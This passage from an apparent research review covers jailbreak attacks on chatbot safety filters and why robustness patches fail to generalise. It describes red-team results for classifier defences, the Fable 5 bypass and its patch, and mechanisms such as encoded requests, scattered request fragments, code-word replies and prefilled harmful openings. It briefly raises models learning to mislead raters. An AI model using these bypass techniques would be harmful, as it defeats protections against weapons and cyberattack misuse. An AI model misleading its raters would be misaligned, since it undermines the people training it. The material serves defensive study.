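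One apparent universal jailbreak was the result of a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged a reply. Many of the best partial results came from exploiting weaknesses in the automatic grader, either by softening a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long replies that happened to mention enough of the expected details.

Willison was disappointed that the contest rewarded only universal jailbreaks, since a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this standard because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who cannot check the answers needs good ones at nearly every step. Their most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance at each step, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰,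 or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and it doesn't apply where a single answer is enough to do damage.

The next version was practical to deploy. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the success rate was 86% without the filters and 4.4% with them.

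Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system that blocked questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it between February 3 and February 10, 2025. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the test, whereas in normal use it could have patched them.

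### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a request through a longer, harmless text. Others had the chatbot answer in code words, which the output filter did not flag because it checked the answer without the prompt. Both attacks worked because each filter checked only one side of the conversation.

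These attacks also made the chatbot less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues' main repair was an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the reply together with the prompt. It needed more computing, so they put a small filter that needs little computing in front of it, which passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final system, this first filter is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal activations the chatbot has already computed. Red-teamers attacked each design, and Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got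 the chatbot to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing, relative to the old design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
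| Probe, then probe and large filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in computing is large and easy to verify. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the old design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average in 198,000 queries, and if the discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Refusals also fell less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the old design, as rebuilt for these tests, had a rate of only 0.073%.

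Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for the old design, after an average of 27 hours, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the third design in the official programme, but experts working outside it found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, but some may still exist, as they did for the third design after the official programme found none.

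### Patching from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers stop trying to build a filter that nobody can beat, and concentrate on noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly. Their best method works as follows:

1. The developers find one successful jailbreak in the chatbot's traffic.
2. A language model summarises its strategy and writes about 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful goals.
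3. The developers retrain an input filter on the original, the imitations and a set of harmless prompts.
4. They adjust the threshold so that the filter blocks no more than it did before.

Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies and three chatbots. With one example of each strategy, the average success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell more than 240-fold. Success rates fell more than 15-fold on variants that the filter had not seen, such as requests in a third simple code when it had been trained on two others. A cruder method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also worked well against repeats of a known attack but much worse against the variants.

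The patches worked against new variants, though less well than against repeats of the original attacks. However, Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, and nobody searched for a new attack on the patched filter. That kind of search defeated the retrained digit detector that Carlini and Wagner studied. Rapid response also depends on somebody noticing the jailbreak, and a patch cannot take back what the first attacker already obtained.

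### Fable 5: launch, bypass and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, and meant Fable's safeguards to make the model safe for everyone. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

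Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had also set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it wider than for any earlier model. It accepted frequent false alarms in biology for the same reason. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reports Anthropic's early figure that the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

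On the evening of Thursday, June 11, two days after the launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. On Friday afternoon the government placed export controls on both models, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, even those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone that evening.

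Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as a way of prompting Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic called it minor because weaker models could do everything Fable had done. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

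The government has said less in public. Its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated case. Officials said they had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no explanation. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

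The technical account therefore comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in the bypass looking minor. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, supported Anthropic, saying the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask. In a later description of its filters, however, Anthropic lists writing exploits among the activities it means Fable to block. The filters did let through something they were supposed to stop, so the claim that the bypass was minor depends on the comparison with other models.

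Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that day that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, the Miami Herald reported.

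The cycle, from Amazon's call to Fable's return, took just under three weeks. The 99% figure measures success against the attack Anthropic had trained on, which is the easiest test for a patch. Anthropic published no figure for variants. If Anthropic's account is right, the patch also did little for security, because anyone it stopped could get the same help from another model.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the episode as a plain failure of guardrails meant to keep Fable from being used for cyberattacks. That is fair if the guardrails had to stop every jailbreak, but Anthropic had said at launch that this was probably impossible and that it expected people to find some.

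Later tests have gone better for Fable than for some of its rivals. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them against four leading models. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it reported finding no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and hundreds for the other two, which were also far cheaper to break. A determined attacker can do better than these stock attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

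### Deciding which exploits matter

The quarrel over Fable was partly about how serious a bypass has to be before anyone should act, and the industry had no agreed scale. Anthropic published a draft in July 2026. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes its purpose as helping organisations decide which weaknesses to fix first. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* sets out its four scores, each from 0 to 3:

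| What the score measures | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that existing tools don't offer | The model performs about as well as one with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can set off an automated attack with little effort |
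| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, so a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability cannot get a high rating, however easy it is to use. Developers should still handle it through their normal procedures.

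Capability gain is measured against a baseline that rises as tools improve. Anthropic's draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner looks for Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon bypass would also have scored zero for capability gain. The framework gives developers and officials a shared question to debate, but someone still has to measure the gain, and the developer under scrutiny will often be best placed to do it. The baseline also moves. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models will be scored as less severe, even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous.

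The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### Costly, narrow and quickly repaired

Anthropic no longer presents its safeguards as a way to prevent every exploit. In its June 12 statement, it said it wanted only narrow jailbreaks to be easy to develop, universal jailbreaks to be very hard, and monitoring to catch whatever succeeded. It began keeping Fable users' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. It has since set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and promises to start work on the most serious ones as soon as it confirms them.

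In this strategy, called defence in depth, the developer uses several imperfect protections so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Fable combines refusal training, classifiers, limits on access and later analysis of how people used the model. Combining protections helps only if they fail on different attacks. Researchers gained little by combining weak detectors for adversarial images. Cunningham and colleagues had more success with the probe and the large filter, whose mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary filters. The pair let through far fewer of a fixed set of recorded jailbreaks than either did alone. Attackers on a commercial chatbot also cannot see the filter's weights, and every failed attempt may draw attention to their account. Image researchers usually assume that attackers face neither limit.

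Developers still aim to prevent universal jailbreaks, and the US government treated even a narrow bypass as grounds for withdrawing a model. But the metrics developers now report, such as hours of effort per jailbreak and how well a filter learns from one example, make sense only if developers expect some attacks to work.

How much safety this provides depends on the harm. It is well suited to weapons that take a novice many steps to build, because a narrow jailbreak helps with few of those steps and the developer has time to fix it. In computer security, a single answer can be enough to do harm. Anthropic's draft scale accounts for this by letting assessors raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if it reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software. The developer can also fix an exploit quickly only if it hears about it. Amazon's researchers reported theirs within days of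 the launch, but a criminal would have had no reason to do so.

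## Explanations of why patches do not carry over to new attacks

Researchers disagree about why a model that has learned to resist one attack so often fails against the next. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) found no consensus on the mechanism even for image classifiers, which researchers have studied longest. Several of the explanations are compatible, and more than one may be true of the same model. But they imply different remedies, so it matters to developers which are right.

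### Image features that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that attackers exploit real patterns in the training images. Besides ears and whiskers, a photograph of a cat may contain faint patterns that are common in cat pictures but that people don't notice. Training for accuracy rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label, including these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the image.

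Suppose there are two categories, y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f is any number computed from the image, scaled to average zero. Then f is

useful if E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful if E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

where S is the set of changes the attacker may make. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, while adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features.

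Their best-known experiment trained a network on pictures with the wrong labels:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another category, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly, so that an ordinary classifier labels it a cat although a person still sees a dog.
3. Put the altered image in a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

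When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new categories at random, the network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. When they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat, it classified 43.7% correctly. The second result is stronger evidence that the network learned from the faint patterns. The visible shapes in those pictures were consistently paired with the wrong category, so the network must have learned the right ones from something else.

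This also explains why attacks transfer between networks, because different networks learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the mislabelled images, and the types that learned most from them were the easiest to fool with attacks computed on another network.

Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that contain no useful pattern and do not transfer, and that a new network learns nothing from them. People may also be better at perceiving non-robust features than the theory suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the labels that computers would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that some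 non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, and may therefore be easier to interpret than they look.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a patch should fail against new kinds of change, because a feature is robust only relative to a particular set of changes. Training against small pixel changes discourages features that such changes can reverse. A feature that a slight rotation would spoil remains useful, so this training does not push the network to drop it.

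Gorton and Lewis propose a different cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. An attacker can then disturb one feature by slightly changing others. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two theories. It argues that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On artificial data with known features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

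### Ordinary errors in many dimensions

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that we should expect to find adversarial examples close to ordinary images, because a classifier that makes occasional mistakes on randomly noisy images will also make mistakes on images with much smaller, well-chosen changes.

For a linear classifier, the distance d from an image to the nearest error is

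d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, μ is the error rate on noisy copies, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, d is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, from the original. Random noise mostly cancels itself out, so an error rate of only 1% at that distance implies an error more than 20 times closer.

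Neural networks are not linear, but the nearest errors Ford and colleagues could find in several of them were about as far away as this formula predicts. A related theorem shows that if any classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. To double that limit, developers would have to cut the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

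One explanation is that an attack finds the nearest point in a large region of errors, and a patch that corrects only that point leaves most of the region in place. Ford and colleagues tested several of the defences that Athalye and colleagues had broken and found that none improved accuracy on noisy inputs. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did improve accuracy on these inputs.

Training on noise also made networks moderately harder to attack, although it had barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Goodfellow and colleagues used noise no larger than the attack, while Ford and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.4, more than ten times the usual limit on CIFAR-10 attacks.

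Errors on noisy images are a good guide to adversarial robustness for photographs, but not for every kind of data. The main counterexample is Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which resists small attacks but handles noise no better than an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network's highly nonlinear behaviour.

### Too little data

Robust classifiers may need more training data than developers have. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD until it classified almost every training image correctly under attack. The patched network classified about 87% of new images correctly without an attack, but only 47% under PGD.

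They then analysed a simple case with two categories, where each image is a list of d numbers scattered around its category's centre and the two centres are on opposite sides of zero. They set the scatter at about d^¼, a level at which one training example is enough to build a linear classifier with at most 1% error on ordinary images. The classifier's weights are mostly noise, but the noise cancels out on ordinary images.

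An attacker can make the noise add up instead. The classifier's score for a typical image is about d, and an attacker who may change each number by ε can shift it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about ε · d^(5/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The shift then falls below d when n exceeds roughly

ε² · √d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better than this. For a fixed ε, the extra data needed grows with the number of pixels.

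Handwritten digits are an exception because their pixels are nearly all black or white. In a model of such data, Schmidt and colleagues found that rounding each value to black or white removes the need for extra examples. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) likewise concludes that the gap between ordinary and robust learning depends on the data.

The steady gains on CIFAR-10 from millions of synthetic images support this explanation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports 74% accuracy under AutoAttack for its best network, but concludes that going far beyond this through scale alone would be impractical. More data also does not protect against attacks outside the threat model.

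### One like-minded opponent in Go

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness in Go programs. A program that faces only an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning may explore too little, and it can settle on a way of judging whether groups are alive that works in its own games but fails badly on ring-shaped groups. A shortage of data in the ordinary sense cannot explain the weakness, because Go programs can generate as many games as their developers can pay for. Convolutional networks are not the sole cause either, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to ring attacks.

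Many Go programs share the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues concluded by elimination that self-play is a likely cause. They did not test this by training a strong program without self-play. Self-play explains how the weakness arose better than it explains why the weakness survived retraining. The victim in the nine-round experiment also played adversaries that built rings, yet it still lost to new variations. It may have seen too little variety in training, or it may generalise poorly from what it saw, and the experiment does not show which.

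### Conflicting training and narrow safety data in chatbots

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why refusal training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with one of the other two. The second is mismatched generalisation. A chatbot learns its abilities from a wide range of text and its refusals from a much narrower set of examples, so it can understand some requests that its safety training never covered.

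"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested the competing-objectives explanation by adding instructions that made the usual refusals hard to write. GPT-4 answered 25% of 32 harmful requests with these instructions, compared with 3% when asked directly. It answered none when the instructions were reversed, so the effect depended on the instructions' content, not just their presence.

The test of mismatched generalisation used requests written in an encoding that people can't easily read. GPT-4 answered 34% of them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it could not understand the encoding. The more capable model was more vulnerable to this attack, though it resisted role-play attacks better.

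Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The role-play attack that worked best on GPT-4, with a 75% success rate, never worked on Claude. Claude also refused a harmless question in the same role-play setting, which suggests that it had learned to reject the form of the attack. Despite this patch, combinations of other techniques succeeded on more than 80% of the requests. For every request, at least one of the 28 attacks that Wei and colleagues tried worked.

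They could not inspect the training of either company's models, so their evidence is indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested the idea with attacks that combine several techniques and claims that the results support mismatched generalisation. But combining techniques could also increase the conflict between objectives, so this result alone does not favour one explanation over the other. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says that why particular jailbreaks work is still poorly understood.

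### Safety training that changes only the first words

Safety training may also affect too little of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots with the base models they were built from. On harmful replies, the two versions' predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens.

A model can reduce the probability of a harmful reply this way because that probability is a product:

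P(reply) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

If training makes the first factor almost zero, the product is almost zero, even if the second factor hasn't changed. Refusal examples rarely change the second factor, because people don't normally write a reply that begins by helping and then refuses.

Qi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B with and without safety training. The version without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 requests. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal and let the model continue, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The safety-trained version gave no harmful replies when it wrote the whole reply itself, but when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, it continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time.

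They then fine-tuned the chatbot on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and turns into a refusal. This reduced the 42.1% success rate to 2.8%. On the same requests, GCG, the attack that computes a string of text, still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. GCG also works by encouraging a compliant opening, so an attack designed for the repaired model might have succeeded more often.

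Later work has mostly tried to explain the pattern. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to a training signal that is strong for early tokens and fades later in the reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to language models' tendency to continue as they began, and warns that even a reply that opens with a refusal can go wrong later.

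*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) switched off the neurons that mattered most for reasoning in two small chatbots and concluded that their safety training did not depend on deep reasoning. Its evidence comes from probes, which measure what a network represents rather than how it answers. Qi and colleagues' main experiments also used small models, so the results may not apply to the largest chatbots. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its remedy is to have the model assess a request and reach an explicit decision before answering, which spreads the effect of training over more of the output.

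### What each explanation predicts

Some of these predictions come from the researchers themselves, and others follow from the mechanism they propose.

| Explanation | More data | More capability | A different training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Little help if the fragile patterns still predict the label | Little help | Helps if it penalises fragile features |
| Errors in noise | Helps if it reduces errors on noisy images | Helps on the same condition | Helps if it rewards accuracy in noise |
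| Too little data | Helps, but may take a great deal | Little help without more data | Not enough without more data |
| Self-play | More of the same games won't help, but varied opponents may | Little help | The choice of opponents matters more |
| Competing objectives | Little help | Little help | Necessary, perhaps from the start of training |
| Mismatched generalisation | Helps if safety data covers as much as the model's abilities | May make things worse | Not enough without broader safety data |
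| Shallow safety training | More ordinary refusals do little, but examples of recovery help | Little help | Helps if it affects later tokens |

OpenAI's results with GPT-Red fit the prediction about broader safety data, since training on varied prompt injections also helped GPT-5.6 resist stronger ones.

### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They fine-tuned most of the models for simple tasks such as detecting spam, without safety training. Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film review classification, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam detection, one model was easier to attack than another a fiftieth of its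 size.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similarly uneven pattern in reward models, which score chatbots' replies during training. Of the three model sizes tested, the middle one was generally the most robust.

Size helped more when Howe and colleagues added adversarial training. Larger models learned more from each attack and often resisted a new kind of attack better, but each example took more computing. At every size they studied, the attack success rate rose when the attacker and defender both doubled their computing. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually need less computing than attack if the trend continues. Their largest model was small by current standards, so this is a long extrapolation.

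### More time to reason

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering, without adversarial training for the tasks. Attacks generally worked less often, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. There were important exceptions, and in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, most requests still succeeded against both models when rephrased in the past tense.

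*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but consistently made them less robust when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that longer reasoning improved accuracy on ordinary questions but reduced safety under every attack tested.

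*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. It proposes that extra computation helps more when an attack resembles the training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. The KataGo results roughly fit this. Extra search did little to protect the unpatched program against the ring attack, but it protected a version retrained over nine rounds from most attacks by outside adversaries.

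Reasoning can also fail at the last step. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites a study of poorly aligned models that recognised harmful prompts and showed strong internal signs of refusal for most of their reasoning, but those signs dropped sharply just before the answer.

### Explanations that could apply to a learned goal

Three of these explanations concern only how a model processes inputs. Errors in noise are dangerous because an attacker can add up tiny changes over thousands of pixels, and a model's aims may not have a similar weakness. The explanations based on superposition and convolutional networks concern how a network represents its inputs. Schmidt and colleagues' calculation also depends on small changes to many numbers, but the broader problem of having too few examples could affect any kind of training.

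The other explanations concern what training rewards or which situations it includes, so they could also apply to goals. This is least obvious for non-robust features, because the faint patterns are specific to vision. But networks learn these patterns because training rewards whatever predicts the label, and training on human ratings may similarly reward whatever predicts a high rating, including a tendency to mislead the raters.

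If training objectives compete, a model could keep an unwanted aim because another part of training still rewards it. Mismatched generalisation and the self-play explanation both suggest that a correction might apply only in situations like those the developers used to train it. If training changes only the opening of a reply, a model could stop showing an unwanted tendency in its first words but still show it in the rest.

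## When hardening against one failure worsens another

A patch can work and still make a model worse at something else. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks far better than an ordinary network but was less accurate on unaltered photographs. Training against one kind of attack can also leave a network weaker against another kind of change to its inputs. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests more often tends to refuse harmless ones more often too. Some of these losses may be unavoidable, while others come from too little data or a badly chosen threat model.

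### Robustness and ordinary accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the loss of ordinary accuracy may be inevitable, and constructed a simple task in which it is. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y the rest of the time.
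- Each weak feature is a random number with average η·y and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03·y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker allowed to change every feature by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the weak features then point to the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

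No classifier can have both advantages. Tsipras and colleagues proved that

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × ordinary error rate

where p is how often the strong feature is right. With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has an error rate of 1%, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% ordinary accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which the strong feature achieves alone.

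The multiplier comes from inputs that look alike but have opposite labels. Without an attack, 5% of the inputs labelled −1 have the wrong strong feature, +1, and weak features that lean towards −1. Under attack, 95% of the inputs labelled +1 show the same pattern. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, even with more training data. If it outputs −1 for this pattern, it gets the 5% right and the 95% wrong, so it loses 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of ordinary accuracy it gains.

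Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the categories in real image collections don't overlap as they do in this task. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different categories differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attacker may change each value by at most 0.031. They found similar gaps in three other collections, except for a few duplicate or very noisy images.

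If categories are far enough apart, a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists. Suppose every two categories are at least 2r apart and the attacker moves an image by less than r. The altered image is then less than r from its own category and more than r from every other, so a classifier that picks the nearest category is always right.

That classifier would have to know every possible image in each category, and nobody does. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also warns that even if a robust classifier exists, a program may not be able to learn it from data. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, as in Schmidt and colleagues', an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on most of its training images but on fewer than half of new ones. Without attacks, its accuracy on new images was 83.5%, compared with 93.8% after ordinary training.

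They blamed poor generalisation and tried dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised one robust network's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 the results were mixed. With dropout, standard adversarial training gained 1.7 points of ordinary accuracy but lost about half a point of robust accuracy.

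*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how extra training examples can do harm even when every label is correct. A version of its argument with invented numbers uses a program that must predict a quantity from two inputs, a and b. The true answer is 2a, so b is irrelevant. The program uses the smallest weights that fit its data, so with no informative data it gives both inputs a weight of 0. It is then trained on one correct example, in which a = 1, b = 1 and the answer is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 1 and 1. The weight on a is now closer to the correct value of 2, but the weight on b has moved away from the correct value of 0. If b varies much more than a in ordinary use, the program's predictions get worse. With enough examples, it would learn both weights correctly.

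If this explanation is right, networks should lose less accuracy from robust training when they have more data. Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels 500,000 extra photographs and a new network then trains adversarially on the original and extra photographs together.

| CIFAR-10 training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
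| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with the extra photographs | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with the extra photographs | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra photographs improved both kinds of accuracy in the adversarially trained network. They also helped the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. The gap in ordinary accuracy between the two networks fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. When the attacker could only rotate or shift the picture, adversarial training raised another network's ordinary accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and its accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%.

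Tsipras and colleagues had observed the opposite trend. In their experiments, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when data was scarce, especially on handwritten digits, and began to reduce it as the training set grew. Both observations may be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, against a weak attacker, the loss of ordinary accuracy first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. Min and colleagues checked this only in simulations.

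For photographs, I would put most of the loss down to limited data and imperfect training, not to a conflict in the task.

The leading robust CIFAR-10 network of 2023, trained on millions of synthetic images, was only a few percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than an ordinary network. The rules of Go don't force a trade-off between robustness and playing strength, although the program that Tseng and colleagues retrained over nine rounds did become weaker.

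### One kind of attack and another

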